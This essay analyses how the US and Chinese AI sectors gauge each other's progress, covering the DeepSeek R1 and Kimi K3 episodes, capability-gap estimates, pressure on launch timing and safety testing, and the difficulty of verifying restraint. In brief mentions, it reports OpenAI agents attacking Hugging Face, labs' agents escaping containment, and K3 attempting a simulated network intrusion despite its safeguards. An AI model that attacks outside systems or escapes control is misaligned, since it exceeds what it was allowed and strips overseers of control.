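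Data centres are much harder to hide. Analysts can estimate a site's power supply from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images and from applications for generators or grid connections. Running 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips takes roughly 150 megawatts, so the power supply sets a rough limit on how many chips a site can run. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, used thermal images to argue that xAI was running 33 gas turbines in Memphis, although its permit application covered 15. The group was concerned about air pollution, but a rival lab could use the same images to estimate xAI's computing power.

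Satellite images of a data centre cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. They also cannot show who has rented the chips, which matters because Chinese labs use data centres abroad.

Executives' posts are the fastest channel for news of rivals' progress and the easiest to use for influence. Even well-informed people can get numbers wrong in them. François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, posted that Astra scored 66 percent under the standard set-up, but ARC Prize's own table gave 62.7 percent.

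### What outsiders cannot see

Public scores cover only models that people outside the lab can test. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for about four months in 2026, so a rival who looked only at released models would have underestimated the company. Epoch AI warns that its estimates may understate the leaders' advantage because closed labs do not always release their best models.

A restricted release hides a model's abilities from some people but not others. When the British and American governments' testing institutes compared Kimi K3 with American closed models, they ran the American ones with safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers, including Chinese labs, cannot do that. British and American officials can therefore know more about an American model's hacking ability than Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, can.

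Labs often guard their training methods most closely, as OpenAI did with o1. But releasing a model still helps rivals, because they can search for a method with more confidence once they know it exists.

Because Chinese labs publish more of their leading models' weights, Americans can probably measure Chinese progress more accurately than the Chinese can measure American progress. This could change if Chinese labs became more secretive. Alibaba kept its most powerful models closed earlier in 2026, but after Xi Jinping praised open-source AI in July, it promised to open its next flagship model, according to Quartz's *A little-known Chinese AI startup shook Wall Street*.

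### DeepSeek R1 in January 2025

DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. It published the weights and a paper, and made the model free to use in its app. *How far behind are open models?* puts R1 about 4.3 months behind the first version of o1 on one measure.

Technology leaders reacted before the markets did. On 22 January Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in Davos that people should take Chinese AI developments very seriously. The next day Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told CNBC, without giving proof, that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100 chips, which American rules barred from export to China. On Sunday 26 January the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on X.

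By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value that day. Liu and Widder attribute the fall to fears that efficient models would reduce demand for its chips.

The same day, Trump told Republican legislators that R1 should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, though he also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. Sam Altman called the model impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

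On Tuesday 28 January David Sacks said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. On Wednesday Dario Amodei published an essay that tried to temper the alarm. He argued that DeepSeek's V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost, though not nearly as low as people were claiming. He did not recommend less rivalry, because he also argued that chip controls had become more important.

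When Nvidia's shares fell sharply, DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure had been public for a month and its R1 model for a week. The popular app and growing press coverage mainly brought existing evidence to a larger audience.

By then many politicians had adopted the Sputnik comparison, but several decisions from those weeks had other origins:

| Decision in 2025 | Date | Link to R1 |
|---|---|---|
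| Trump repeals the order requiring safety reports from AI companies | 20 January | None; his party had promised it in 2024 |
| OpenAI and partners announce Stargate, a $500 billion data centre plan | 21 January | None; construction in Texas had begun in 2024 |
| OpenAI releases o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model | 31 January | Weak; in December it had planned the release for about that date |
| Australia bans DeepSeek from government devices | 4 February | Direct |
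| OpenAI shows users more of its models' reasoning | 6 February | Strong; Altman credited R1 with changing OpenAI's position |
| Washington requires licences for H20 chips | April | Partial; legislators cited DeepSeek, but officials had discussed limits earlier |
| OpenAI releases open-weight models | August | Probable; after R1, Altman said the company needed a different approach to open source |

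Altman's promise to bring releases forward is the clearest sign that R1 sped up an American lab, but o3-mini came out roughly when OpenAI had planned. The best-supported changes at OpenAI made the company somewhat more open. R1 also gave supporters of chip controls a new argument and, by the third test, may have driven the timing of the H20 decision.

DeepSeek built R1 with far less computing power than people thought a competitive model needed, which could have led Americans to spend less. Liu and Widder found that American officials instead argued for building data centres and energy supply faster. R1 was famous, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work, whereas people did use later models such as Kimi K3 for such work.

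### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Kimi K3 was a surprise mainly because of its timing. According to *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026), many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to approach the best American ones for another six months. In Arena's blind tests, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, or building the parts of a website or program that users see.

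A day after the release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said America's commanding lead was gone. The newsletter Interconnects estimated that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. An analyst interviewed for MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* thought a cheaper OpenAI model was still better.

Share prices fell again, but Gordon notes that a chip selloff had already begun. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC lost 7 percent, while Nvidia was down only 1.2 percent by early afternoon in New York, compared with 17 percent on the worst day of the R1 shock. Z.ai, a Chinese competitor of Moonshot, fell by almost 30 percent. Investors evidently saw K3 as a threat to a Chinese company as well as to American ones, which talk of a two-country race obscured.

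Officials in Washington reacted within a week. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction foreign companies that stole American technology. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. Hamit notes that some industry experts doubted Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models had come out so close together.

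The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026, carefully compared K3 with leading models. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In another test, which used 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained the most serious level of control, while the best models gained it on an average of 20 flaws.

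The assessment also found that K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this success does not mean that K3 could attack a well-protected company.

K3 gave officials a prominent example of a Chinese lab said to be renting restricted chips, and in November Washington limited such rentals. There is less evidence that K3 sped up the development of any American model. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 when K3 appeared. In August OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, even though K3 had just made the Chinese labs seem closer to catching up.

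### How quickly leaders respond

Leaders comment sooner when a rival's progress is visible. Altman responded publicly to R1 after a week, and Bessent and Kratsios responded to K3 after five and six days, respectively.

Government decisions have not sped up nearly as much. Truman publicly ordered work on the hydrogen bomb 130 days after he announced the Soviet atomic test. The US government required licences for the H20 about 12 weeks after R1 appeared, and its rule on rented computing power came four months after K3. These cases differ too much for a strict comparison, and R1 and K3 were not the only causes of the US decisions. But they give little reason to think governments now make major decisions within days of seeing a rival's progress.

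Training a large model takes three months or more, so within a week of a rival's release, a chief executive can bring forward a launch, cut a price or shorten safety tests, but cannot train a better model. Rapid news about rivals therefore puts the most pressure on decisions such as launch timing and safety testing, where haste can directly reduce safety. Google's hurried launch of Bard after ChatGPT fits this pattern.

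### Who joins the argument

R1 and K3 drew attention from people who do not normally follow AI research. Millions tried DeepSeek's app, investors sold shares and legislators called for tighter controls. None of them gained the power to decide on OpenAI's releases or the Commerce Department's licences, so those decisions stayed with much the same people.

Investors made company leaders justify their spending. Two days after Nvidia's shares fell, analysts questioned Mark Zuckerberg, who controlled Meta, about the company's plan to spend $60 billion to $65 billion that year. Investors had briefly seemed to think that cheaper models made such spending unnecessary, but Zuckerberg kept the plan and argued that heavy spending would become an advantage.

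Wider attention can also help people who already want a policy. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that American chief executives would have little reason to lobby Washington against open-weight models unless they saw the models as a serious competitive threat. Dean Ball of OpenAI warned on X that a world dominated by such models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in that argument.

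### Whether better estimates calm the race

If fear of a rival is exaggerated, accurate estimates should reduce it. Several organisations now publish estimates of the capability gap. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an estimate from CAISI, the American government's testing centre. AISI, its British counterpart, measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. Epoch AI lists its successive estimates in *Open-weight models*.

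| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, overall ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese and American models, overall ability | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, tested April 2026, reported by Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 and the best American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, overall ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
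| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because the categories "open-weight" and "Chinese" only partly overlap. Google and OpenAI have released open-weight models, and Alibaba has closed ones. The estimates also depend on the skill being tested. AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on short hacking tasks, but only one from November 2025 on longer ones. It was therefore about four months behind on the short tasks and seven on the longer ones.

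Epoch's two figures for May 2026 come from different definitions of catching up. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date when the leading model was not clearly better. Because each score is uncertain, they recalculated the index many times with resampled benchmark results. They counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of these calculations. This gave an average gap of four months. The gap rose to six months when they required the open model's main estimate to be higher than the leading model's.

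Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. By its main estimate, K2.6 had not caught up. But a looser test that compares plausible ranges might treat the two models as level, because K2.6's range (148.4 to 159.3) overlaps with Gemini's (150.8 to 161.4).

The July tests still showed a large gap in hacking, which contradicts the claim that China had erased the American lead, at least in that area. The estimates also contradict the idea that Chinese labs are years behind. Epoch's overall gap between open and closed models grew from three months to four between its two studies, but the studies covered different periods and both ended before K3.

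There is little evidence that the corrections calmed anyone in power. Before K3, American leaders and officials took comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind, according to Axios. That comfort made K3 more of a shock. The government's own evidence that K3 was well behind at hacking came a day after Kratsios's accusation, but Washington still tightened its chip rules in November. Officials could defend tighter rules while maintaining that K3 was behind, because a country may want to protect a lead it knows it has.

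An accurate estimate of the gap between rivals can also cause alarm. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model predicts more risk when a small lead is decisive and two capable rivals learn that they are close. An official who expects self-improving AI within a year may think a four-month lead justifies cutting safety tests, while one who expects AI to change the economy over decades may think the same lead is trivial. Better measurement of the gap cannot settle their disagreement, which is about how much a lead matters.

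### Openness that proves restraint and openness that gives away secrets

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state would prefer restraint if its rival also held back, and races only because it expects the rival to race. If so, a reliable way to check the rival's conduct could stop the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, learning the rival's plans would not change a state's choice, because it does better by racing whatever the rival does.

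Katzke and Futerman explain why visibility could be dangerous. If a government believed that superintelligence would let its rival defeat its nuclear forces, it might attack first if it saw evidence that the rival was close. They think a project of the necessary size would probably be impossible to hide. They conclude that states should agree on restraint before anyone gets that close, and that states could verify the agreement because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI.

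That last assumption looks weak in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI use versions of their commercial AI to help develop its successors, and chips that serve customers can also train models. The more alike serving customers and developing new AI look, the more an inspector has to see to tell them apart.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states often reject arms control because any inspection thorough enough to prove compliance would also reveal information a rival could use against the inspected state. Iraq, one of their cases, feared in the 1990s that UN weapons inspections would help its enemies, and American intelligence did use the inspections to eavesdrop.

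A lab that wanted to prove it had paused training would also have to choose between offering weak evidence and revealing its work to rivals. Publishing its data centres' power use would reveal almost nothing about its methods, but it would prove little, because serving customers also uses power and the lab could train elsewhere. Records of every large computing job would be more convincing, but a rival might infer from them which experiments had worked. Handing over the code and latest weights would prove much more, but it would give the rival the model itself.

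An independent evaluator could inspect the detailed records and tell rivals only whether the lab was keeping its promise. This would reduce the conflict, but both sides would have to trust the evaluator, and American labs have limited evaluators' access to protect their intellectual property. Finding an evaluator that both Washington and Beijing trusted would be even harder.

Publishing safety information can also help attackers. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before all users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Similarly, if a lab explains how its agents escaped, the details would help other labs close the same gap but might also help someone exploit it.

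Secrecy is less useful if rivals will soon catch up anyway. After the accusations against Moonshot, Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reported its technology editor's view that a country cannot stop software at its border and should strengthen its own defences. Good defences would also make it safer for a lab to let inspectors in, because safety would depend less on keeping every ability secret. But they would not protect the lab's commercial lead, so its investors might still object to inspections.
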